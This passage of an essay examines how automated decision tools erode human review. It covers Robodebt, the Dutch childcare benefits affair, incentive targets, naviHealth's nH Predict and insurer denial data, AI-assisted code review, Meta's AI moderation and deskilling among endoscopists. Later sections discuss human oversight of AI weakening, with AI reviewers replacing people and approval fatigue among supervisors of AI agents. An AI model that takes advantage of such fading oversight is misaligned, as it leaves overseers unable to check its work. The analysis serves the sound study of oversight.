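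By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the Ombudsman was investigating. DSS gave him a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law or court case. In April he reported that the scheme had serious practical problems but that its rules accurately reflected the legislation. The paper by Meers and colleagues repeats his view that the debts were accurate on the information available. He formed that view before anyone had established that DSS had misled his office. Ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was legal.

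The Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which heard appeals from individual recipients, rejected averaging in a number of cases. DHS applied each ruling to the person who had appealed and otherwise ignored it. In August 2018 a law firm told DSS in draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but the department neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged data alone. It settled the second case with a court declaration that such data was not enough to establish a debt.

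### What it cost

In 2026 the Federal Court approved a new settlement for the scheme's victims. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. He also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt claim.

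In 2020 the government agreed to refund the money and cancel the unpaid debts. Recipients received about $112 million more in 2022 from a first settlement. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants hadn't seen. Their lawyers sought to reopen the case, and the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, depending on their case, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

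The budget results were also poor. The commission estimated that the government spent $971 million running, suspending and winding back the scheme. At a press conference about the report, the responsible minister quoted its net cost estimate of $565 million (Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*). The difference, $406 million, is less than a tenth of the planned savings. Some of the money went on work the software was supposed to replace, because the online system performed so badly that DHS had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

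The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. That is close to the sum of the false debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government was never owed.

The dates only partly fit the horizon example. Morrison left the social services portfolio in September 2015, a year before the full online launch, and the largest compensation payment came more than a decade after the budget that promised the savings. But the harm was public within about three months of the launch. A short horizon can help explain why the government adopted Robodebt, but it is a much weaker explanation for why the government kept it for almost three years after January 2017, by which time, in the Royal Commission's view, its unfairness and probable illegality were apparent.

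### Budget pressure and deliberate deception

The commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, after an investigation with more than 40 witnesses, the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation aren't admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

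It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Morrison. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared from the proposal. He rejects that finding. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without meeting the legal definition of corruption.

Budget pressure is well documented. In a passage that Beach quotes, the Royal Commission described "a pervasive sense of pressure" that "filtered down the management hierarchy". This pressure explains why officials wanted to do without compliance officers. They did not need to deceive anyone about this, because working online was openly part of the plan.

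Deception then mattered because it kept the scheme's legal problems from Cabinet and, in 2017, from the Ombudsman. An honest submission would have told Cabinet that averaging needed new legislation to change people's entitlements retrospectively. The Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition in parliament and among the public. An honest account to the Ombudsman could have led him to question the scheme's legality two years before the Solicitor-General did.

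Incentives do not fully explain Robodebt, since the DSS lawyers who warned against averaging in 2014 worked for the same government and gave sound advice. But punishing two dishonest officials would leave the next department with the same reason to promise savings from work that nobody will do. The legal scholar Terry Carney, whose criticism of averaging had helped prompt the 2018 advice, makes a similar point in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. He argues that the reforms that followed Robodebt protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes.

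The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the two agencies give the finance department the data and assumptions behind their forecasts of savings from compliance work. Had this been required when Robodebt was proposed, finance staff could have asked how 866,857 cases would produce $1.1 billion if nobody checked them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax administration wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. Parents who had made small mistakes, or couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the childcare costs, often had to repay the whole year's benefit. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government,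 which resigned in January 2021.

Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch software gave applications a risk score and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official received no explanation of why the software had chosen a case. The Dutch government kept human reviewers but withheld information they needed, whereas Australia largely removed them. In both countries, recipients had to produce old records to keep money the state had already paid them.

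Amnesty also reported that the tax administration expected its fraud controls to recover enough money to cover their own cost. Such an expectation can distort judgement even without a multi-year savings forecast, because a wrong repayment demand counts towards the total, at least until someone overturns it. The government was also under strong political pressure after press reports in 2013 of organised benefit fraud. The need to recover costs may have made officials more willing to apply the harsh repayment rule, but the rule itself came from an interpretation of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

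## Performance targets for the people who review

Robodebt's planners expected to save money by doing without reviewers. An organisation that keeps reviewers has to decide what counts as good work, and the easiest things to count are those its software already records, such as how many cases a reviewer closes or how often she agrees with the tool. Cigna's monthly scorecards are one example. If Ruth's caseworker needs a good appraisal to keep her job, a target based on these counts can make her check less, even though her training and formal authority stay the same.

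### Rewarding speed when nobody measures care

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the standard model of incentive pay, a worker has one task, and a stronger reward makes her work harder at it. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, she has several tasks, some of which her employer can't measure well, and pay also affects how she divides her attention among them. They used this to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure part of the job. One of their examples was a teacher who, if paid by test scores, might spend less time encouraging her pupils' curiosity.

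Their full model also deals with risk and noisy measurements, but a simpler version is enough to show the effect. Ruth's caseworker puts effort m into the measured task, closing cases quickly, and effort u into the unmeasured one, looking for errors. The agency pays her a bonus b for each unit of m. It pays nothing for u, but she likes to do the job properly, and each unit of care is worth g to her. Effort is tiring, and hurrying makes it harder to be careful, so her effort costs her

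½m² + ½u² + k × m × u,

where k measures how strongly the two tasks compete. She chooses m and u to make b × m + g × u, minus this cost, as large as possible. If k is between 0 and 1 and neither answer is negative, she chooses

m = (b − k × g) / (1 − k²)

u = (g − k × b) / (1 − k²).

In the second equation, b has a minus sign, so a bigger bonus for speed reduces care. The table uses g = 6 and k = 0.5, and assumes that a unit of care is worth three times as much to the agency as a unit of speed.

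| Bonus for speed (b) | Effort on speed (m) | Effort on care (u) | Value to the agency (m + 3u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A manager who sees only the second column will think each increase in the bonus worked, but the value of the caseworker's effort has fallen by a third, even before subtracting the cost of the bonus.

The result holds only if the tasks compete. The bonus has no effect on care if k is zero, and increases it if k is negative. The latter could happen if a caseworker studied the payroll system to work faster and then found it easier to spot a moved payday.

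For a speed bonus to reduce the value to the agency, care also has to be valuable enough. If a unit of care were worth only one and a half times as much as a unit of speed, raising the bonus would increase that value from 9 to 12. An agency whose tool made very few errors might be in this position and would be right to reward speed.

The agency could also measure care, for example by fully re-checking a random sample of the caseworker's decisions, and reward her for accuracy. In the example, care would not fall if the reward for each unit of it were half as large as the bonus for speed. Holmström and Milgrom suggested another option, putting the tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the rest in another. One clerk could then have a target for volume while a colleague on a fixed salary looked for errors.

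### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it to control something. He was writing about the money supply. The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on university audits.

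In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out what is now called Campbell's law: the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor. He cited the sociologist Peter Blau's study of an employment office, where staff held quick and ineffective interviews when they were judged by the number of cases they handled, and concentrated on the easiest cases when they were judged by the number of people they placed in jobs.

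Goodhart's law is mainly about a measure losing its meaning, and Campbell's law also covers damage to the work being measured. Both can happen when an organisation sets a target for agreement with a tool. Suppose Ruth's agency requires its caseworkers to agree with at least 95 percent of the recommendations to stop a benefit. In the earlier example, 67 out of 100 such recommendations were wrong. A caseworker who meets the target can reject at most five of those 100, so at least 62 claimants wrongly lose their money. The agency's records show 95 percent agreement, as they might if the tool were excellent.

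A target for agreement with the system can do more harm than a target for speed. A caseworker with a speed target loses time when she looks for errors, but she can report the ones she finds. With an agreement target, every error she reports lowers her score.

### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed sum for each member. The insurer must cover what Medicare covers, and it keeps more of the money if members' recovery costs less. In traditional Medicare in 2022, an average stay in a skilled nursing facility (a nursing home that provides medical care and rehabilitation) cost about $14,650, while thirty days of home health visits cost about $1,900.

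Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT investigated how insurers limit these stays, in a 2023 series that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. They focused on naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 for about $2.5 billion. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

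naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar people in a database. The database held 4 million patient records in 2018, according to MedCity News (2018), and 6 million by the time of STAT's articles. A naviHealth case manager enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and abilities, such as how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The tool then estimates how much therapy he will need, how long he will stay and on what date he should leave.

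In 2019 naviHealth's algorithm predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom. More than a year later a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment. Her case shows how closely an insurer could follow the prediction, but it can't show the effect of the targets that STAT reported, because it came before them and before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth.

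### The 1 percent target

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth expected its case managers in 2022 to keep nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the number of days nH Predict had estimated. For 2023, the company narrowed the margin to less than 1 percent.

For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 3 percent is about twelve hours and 1 percent about four. But naviHealth applied the target, "<1% overall", to a case manager's patients as a group rather than to each one. If the tool predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, she met the target if their stays added up to under 101 days. She could let one patient stay a week longer if others left early enough to offset it. The 2023 figure also included patients who went home early by choice or soon returned to hospital, so a patient who relapsed on the third day of a predicted seventeen would apparently have improved the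 case manager's score.

An overall target is more flexible than a four-hour limit, but it may still leave a single case manager very little room. STAT interviewed one who had 27 patients on her list. If each stays about 17 days, roughly 48 stays end in a month. The tool would predict a total of 816 days for those stays, so a 1 percent margin is about 8 days. If we assume that the tool is right on average and that individual stays vary around its predictions with a standard deviation of 8 days, the total would typically vary by about 55 days by chance. A case manager who did not influence the stays would miss the target in about 44 percent of months. To meet it in 19 months out of 20, she would have to shorten the average stay by 1.7 days.

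Across 100,000 patients, this luck would change the total by only about 0.15 percent. A variance of 1 percent can therefore be a useful statistic for senior managers when it covers the whole company, but for one employee it mostly reflects which patients she happened to get. A naviHealth spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, but a presentation STAT reviewed tracked case managers' results against it month by month.

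Former case managers said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, which included the target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload, so the target wasn't the only reason. She said supervisors had also told her that too many of her patients were appealing.

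This resembles the multitask model, with agreement as the measured task and clinical judgement as the unmeasured one. The presentation also included the number of patients each case manager handled per day and the share she met in person. None of the measures STAT describes recorded whether patients managed safely at home.

### UnitedHealth's reply

UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses nH Predict to refuse care or rewards employees for doing so. It said that medical directors make every adverse decision, using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that if a case manager missed the target, supervisors would look into the reasons, and that they wouldn't judge her on the target alone or apply it to an individual patient. The company has maintained that the tool is only a guide. It told KFF Health News that it doesn't use nH Predict for coverage decisions, and naviHealth called it a "care-support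 tool" on its website.

Case managers assembled the records and chose whether to ask for more days or recommend that the insurer stop paying, though a doctor signed the final decision. A target for case managers can therefore influence a decision even if the doctor has no target. The doctor may also depend heavily on the case manager's work. In 2021, when staff complained that one doctor kept overruling their recommendations for longer care, a supervisor told them that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth said it wasn't aware of the complaint and that it trains its doctors to read the whole file.

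There is also a reasonable case for shorter stays, because nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees told STAT that nH Predict had helped them understand what a patient needed, but they objected to how managers used the discharge date it predicted. One said that before UnitedHealth bought the company, the tool was used to estimate how long a patient would stay, and afterwards "you'd better make it happen or there's consequences".

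Once staff work towards the predicted date, the company can no longer test the tool by comparing its predictions with actual stays. If a patient leaves on day 17 because the insurer stops paying on day 17, the prediction looks accurate whether or not he was well enough to go. naviHealth said its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so shortened stays could also influence later predictions. A comparison of patients' health before and after the target was introduced would be much better evidence of its effect, but neither naviHealth nor STAT has published one.

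### Denial rates in the Senate report

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance business), Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. The subcommittee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report and chose which documents to quote. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) described the report as part of a pattern of Democratic scrutiny of these insurers.

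The report mostly concerns prior authorisation, in which a doctor must ask the insurer for approval before treatment. The staff obtained figures that insurers don't have to publish about post-acute care, the care patients receive after a hospital stay. The table shows the share of requests that UnitedHealthcare initially denied.

| Type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
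| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |

Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. A regulator who saw just the overall rate would have missed the change.

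The increase came while UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation. In early 2021 it tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that staff had to review. The model didn't issue denials, but according to the minutes of an internal committee, the tests produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning that clinicians who used the model denied more requests. The committee tentatively approved it the following month.

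The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence against the requests that reviewers had missed the first time. If that is correct, the model made reviews faster and more accurate, and the committee had good reason to approve it. But a tool that is good at finding reasons to refuse will increase denials even if reviewers miss just as many reasons to approve. UnitedHealthcare could have settled this by having doctors re-examine a random sample of the cases in full, without the model, and count both kinds of missed evidence. The minutes quoted in the report mention no such test.

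The timing is also weak evidence that automation caused the rise. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing facilities had already tripled in 2020, before the committee saw the model and before naviHealth took over these requests in 2021. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. CVS denied between 18 and 20 percent of such requests every year, well above UnitedHealthcare's rate in 2022. Emergency rules during the pandemic had also temporarily relaxed some conditions for admission.

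nH Predict in particular can't explain the whole increase. UnitedHealth has stated in court that naviHealth doesn't use it for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. From the table and the number of requests, UnitedHealthcare issued about 52,000 more denials in 2022 than in 2019, and about 40 percent of these were for those two types of facility.

These figures don't measure the effect of the 1 percent target, because they record who got into a facility, not how long the insurer paid for the stay. The report relies on STAT for its account of pressure to follow the algorithm. The Association of Health Care Journalists counted at least ten citations of STAT's work, so the report doesn't independently confirm the target.

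### "Mistake" approvals at CVS

The CVS documents are more useful as evidence of what managers counted. In 2019 CVS tested a model that would automatically approve requests for inpatient care. CVS tried two settings on past requests from Medicare Advantage members, one to "Maximize savings" and one to "Maximize auto-approvals". It counted a request as a "Mistake" if the model approved it but CVS staff thought it should have been denied.

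| Setting | "Mistake" rate | Net result for CVS |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize savings | 1.5% | gain of about $3.6 million |
| Maximize auto-approvals | 2.1% | loss of more than $400,000 |

With the savings setting, the "Mistake" rate was 5.2 percent for post-acute care and 0.5 percent for acute hospital care. CVS staff then suggested automatically approving only 2 percent of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2 percent for Medicare Advantage as a whole.

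The test treated the judgement of CVS staff as correct. If a reviewer had wrongly refused a patient and the model approved her, the approval counted as the model's mistake. Such a test can't detect wrong denials by staff, and using it to tune the model teaches the model to repeat them. The test shows how the company defined an error. It doesn't show what happened to patients between 2019 and 2022, because CVS didn't use the model for real decisions until May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities.

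CVS's estimates help explain why it worried so much about approvals. In October 2022 it calculated that automating up to 174,000 initial reviews across its business would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 each. It estimated that 225,000 denials saved $2.5 billion, or about $11,000 each, roughly 145 times as much per case.

An insurer that saves money by denying requests has little reason to abolish the reviews that lead to denials. In March 2022, CVS set aside a plan to require prior authorisation less often, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". The plan would have reduced work for doctors and for CVS's own reviewers. Cost pressure therefore preserved human review at CVS as a way to control spending. CVS maintained that its software could only approve requests and that people made all the final denials.

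CVS also considered performance measures for the reviewers. In January 2022 a senior employee listed a goal of sending fewer "unnecessary" cases to doctors. According to the subcommittee's staff, the manager's reply implied that CVS would judge this screening partly by how often doctors denied the cases they received. A doctor who approved many of them would then make the screening look less successful. If a related software project succeeded, CVS also planned to have a review team that would be judged partly on how much it reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. CVS ended the software project in 2023.

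At Humana, managers seem to have influenced reviewers without any new software. In November and December 2021, more than a hundred reviewers voted on sample requests for long-term acute care hospitals before and after a presentation. The correct answer was denial both times, and the December slides stressed that such care was a "high cost intervention". Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9 percent in 2020 to 61.4 percent in 2022, an increase the report gives as 54 percent. But Humana had suspended some of its requirements during the pandemic, and the rate was already 57.3 percent in 2019. In some of its other training cases, the correct answer was approval.

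### The Lokken lawsuit

A court may get better evidence of how naviHealth used its targets. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Other families have joined and want to represent everyone in the same position. The "90 percent error rate" often quoted from their complaint is the share of appealed denials that were reversed.

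Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealthcare had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. As in the California case against Cigna, the dispute is about whether the company kept a promise of human review, so the families could win without proving that nH Predict's estimates were inaccurate.

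UnitedHealth wanted the court to examine first whether the company had used the tool in place of doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused in its *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025), so the families can also gather evidence about other members. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set new deadlines for evidence and for the request to represent a wider class. In August UnitedHealth filed the *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). The families oppose it in the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), partly because they think UnitedHealth waited too long to raise a new defence. Under that defence, the filed-rate doctrine, courts generally can't award damages that would in effect change a price approved by a regulator. It matters here because the families want part of their premiums back.

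The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) is the most important ruling on targets. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and what savings the company expected from naviHealth in post-acute care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the source code or the underlying data. The judge left open whether the company used the tool to decide coverage, an idea UnitedHealth calls a "faulty premise".

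UnitedHealth had produced performance records only for medical directors. The judge ordered it to also produce documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators who recommend how long patients stay. The families can use these to compare how naviHealth treated its staff before and after UnitedHealth bought it, and to check whether people who missed the target lost pay or their jobs.

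## More decisions than reviewers can examine

A target changes how a reviewer spends her time, and a larger caseload reduces the time she has for each case. Suppose that Ruth's agency has ten caseworkers who each spend six hours a day on reviews, a total of 3,600 minutes. If the tool makes 300 recommendations a day, each gets 12 minutes. If the agency then extends the tool to three more benefits and the number rises to 1,200, each gets 3 minutes. The time for each review has fallen by three-quarters, even though the agency hasn't cut staff, rewritten the procedure or set a target for speed.

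To keep spending 12 minutes on each case, the agency would need thirty more caseworkers. It could instead let cases wait, but the queue would grow by 900 a day and reach 18,000 after 20 working days, enough to occupy the whole team for another 60. Or the caseworkers could examine 300 cases a day properly and let the other 900 through unexamined. A manager would have to approve the new posts, take responsibility for the queue or sign off the exemption. Caseworkers can hurry without permission, so they are likely to do that first.

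### A software company doubles its output

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of code review. A developer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, and a colleague normally reads and approves it before the change goes into the product. The records show who looked at each request and whether they wrote anything, although these decisions aren't about people.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a "2×" goal to double productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The study uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April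 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over the same period. On their preferred estimate, AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also checked whether people had met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the median request had grown from 35 lines to 61.

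Across the company, requests rose 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many requests. The share of requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The table applies these shares to a company that starts with 100 requests.

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
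| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more requests than before, even though the percentage they commented on fell. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those requests carefully. But the number of requests that no person reviewed grew ninefold.

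AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of requests they covered rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Part of this shift was deliberate, because late in the period the company began to let AI approve some requests by itself. The loss of human review also wasn't limited to code written by AI. Among requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review.

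### Did quality hold?

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who merged an AI-written change were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the following two weeks. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though a footnote shows that it fell from 91 to 85 percent. These results may mean that the company lost little when people read less of the code, either because the AI reviewers caught the same faults or because the human reviewers had never caught many.

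But these measures could also look good because the checks had stopped catching bad code. A reviewer who approves everything produces a high merge rate. Developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault, which is less likely when people don't read the code. The researchers estimated that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all requests grew 1.8-fold. The new code may have had more faults, or developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. The researchers had no data from the company's issue tracker that could show which explanation was right.

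He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss many defects, service failures and long-term maintenance problems. The company could learn more by fully re-checking random samples of changes from 2024 and 2026. Until then, the evidence that human review fell is much stronger than the evidence that the fall did no harm.

This is also only one company, and an enthusiastic one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a milder effect across code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Changes with traceable AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to get a human review than other changes, whose review rate stayed at about 80 percent. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, which suggests that reviewers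 were paying less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects were closed without any explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster than core members did, although newcomers would seem to need more checking.

### Meta's moderators and risk reviewers

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a similar problem of scale. In March 2026 it announced that AI would take over much of the work of the outside contractors who check posts for rule violations, The Tech Portal reported. Staff would still review complex cases.

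In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of all requests for human moderation at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta planned to raise this share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year, and the change was expected to save billions of dollars annually. The plan also covers adverts (MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026)). Hutchinson's (2026) headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives the target as a share of staff instead of requests. The two shares could differ, because the remaining requests could take much longer than average if they are the hard ones.

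Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality. It says that in its latest tests the AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10 percent more violations. But one employee told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight for such a fast change. In November, staff told the Guardian that the systems handle nuance badly, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get wrong decisions corrected (Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). The Guardian also reported that some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their people (quoted by Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*).

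Outsiders can't check either side's claims very well. The employees are anonymous and may see an unrepresentative set of failures. Meta's statement, as Dupré quotes it, leaves out who decided what counted as a mistake, which languages the tests covered and how long the human moderators had for each post. If the moderators had only seconds, the AI beat hurried people, and careful ones might still do better than the AI. Average accuracy can also improve while decisions in a less common language get worse.

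A 13 percent reduction in mistakes is fairly small compared with possible changes in volume. If moderators would make 100 mistakes in a batch of posts, the AI would make 87. If Meta then used the AI to check 15 percent more posts of the same kind, the total would return to 100. The comparison might also depend on earlier human judgements, because Meta trained the models on its reviewers' past decisions.

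There is a good argument for having AI do some of this work even if it is no more accurate than human moderators, because they spend their days looking at violent and abusive material and many suffer for it. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur, who points out that critics object to the trauma when people do the job and to the lost jobs and accountability when AI does.

Meta is making a similar change to its own product reviews. In 2025 NPR reported from internal documents that the company wanted AI to do up to 90 percent of the assessments of potential harm from new features, which people had long carried out before launch (Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments*). A product team fills in a questionnaire, and the system usually gives an "instant decision" listing the risks that the team must address. Meta said that it would leave only "low-risk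 decisions" to AI and keep people for novel and complex issues, but NPR reported that it was also considering AI reviews for risks to young people, violent content and misinformation. Both the system and a human assessor have to rely on answers from people who want to launch the feature, but the human can ask a follow-up question about something the form left out.

### What a hurried reviewer misses

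With three minutes per case, Ruth's caseworker has time to read little more than the tool's summary. This makes her especially prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Nothing in the summary would make her think of a moved payday, and she sees the recommendation before she has formed her own view.

Giving reviewers more time won't necessarily solve the problem if errors are rare. Suppose the agency improves its tool until only one recommendation in a thousand is wrong. At 120 cases a day, the caseworker sees a wrong one about every eight working days. If she approves all the others without reading them, she is right every time and finishes early. When she misses the wrong one, she probably never finds out, so she learns from experience that checking is pointless.

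Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on this loss of vigilance. They describe "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. An agent keeps asking its user for permission, and after enough harmless requests the user stops reading them. They also cite psychological research in which people handle routine decisions quickly and by habit, and find it hard to switch to slow, careful reasoning in the middle of a task. A person reviewing a reliable tool has to make that switch without knowing in advance when it will be needed.

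### Do doctors lose the skill?

A reviewer who relies on a tool for long enough may also lose the ability to work without it. Researchers can study this in doctors who perform colonoscopies. Some now use software that marks possible growths on the screen, and their results without it show whether they can still find growths themselves.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients in the two periods may have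 differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

A Norwegian trial had a different result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

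| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its baseline once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the result for that group is less certain.

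The two studies' results are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In the Polish study, exposure to AI multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by an estimated 0.69 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, and a loss in that range would lower a detection rate of 28 percent to between 23 and 26 percent. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but a moderate loss fits both studies, while a loss as large as the Polish estimate doesn't fit the Norwegian study well.

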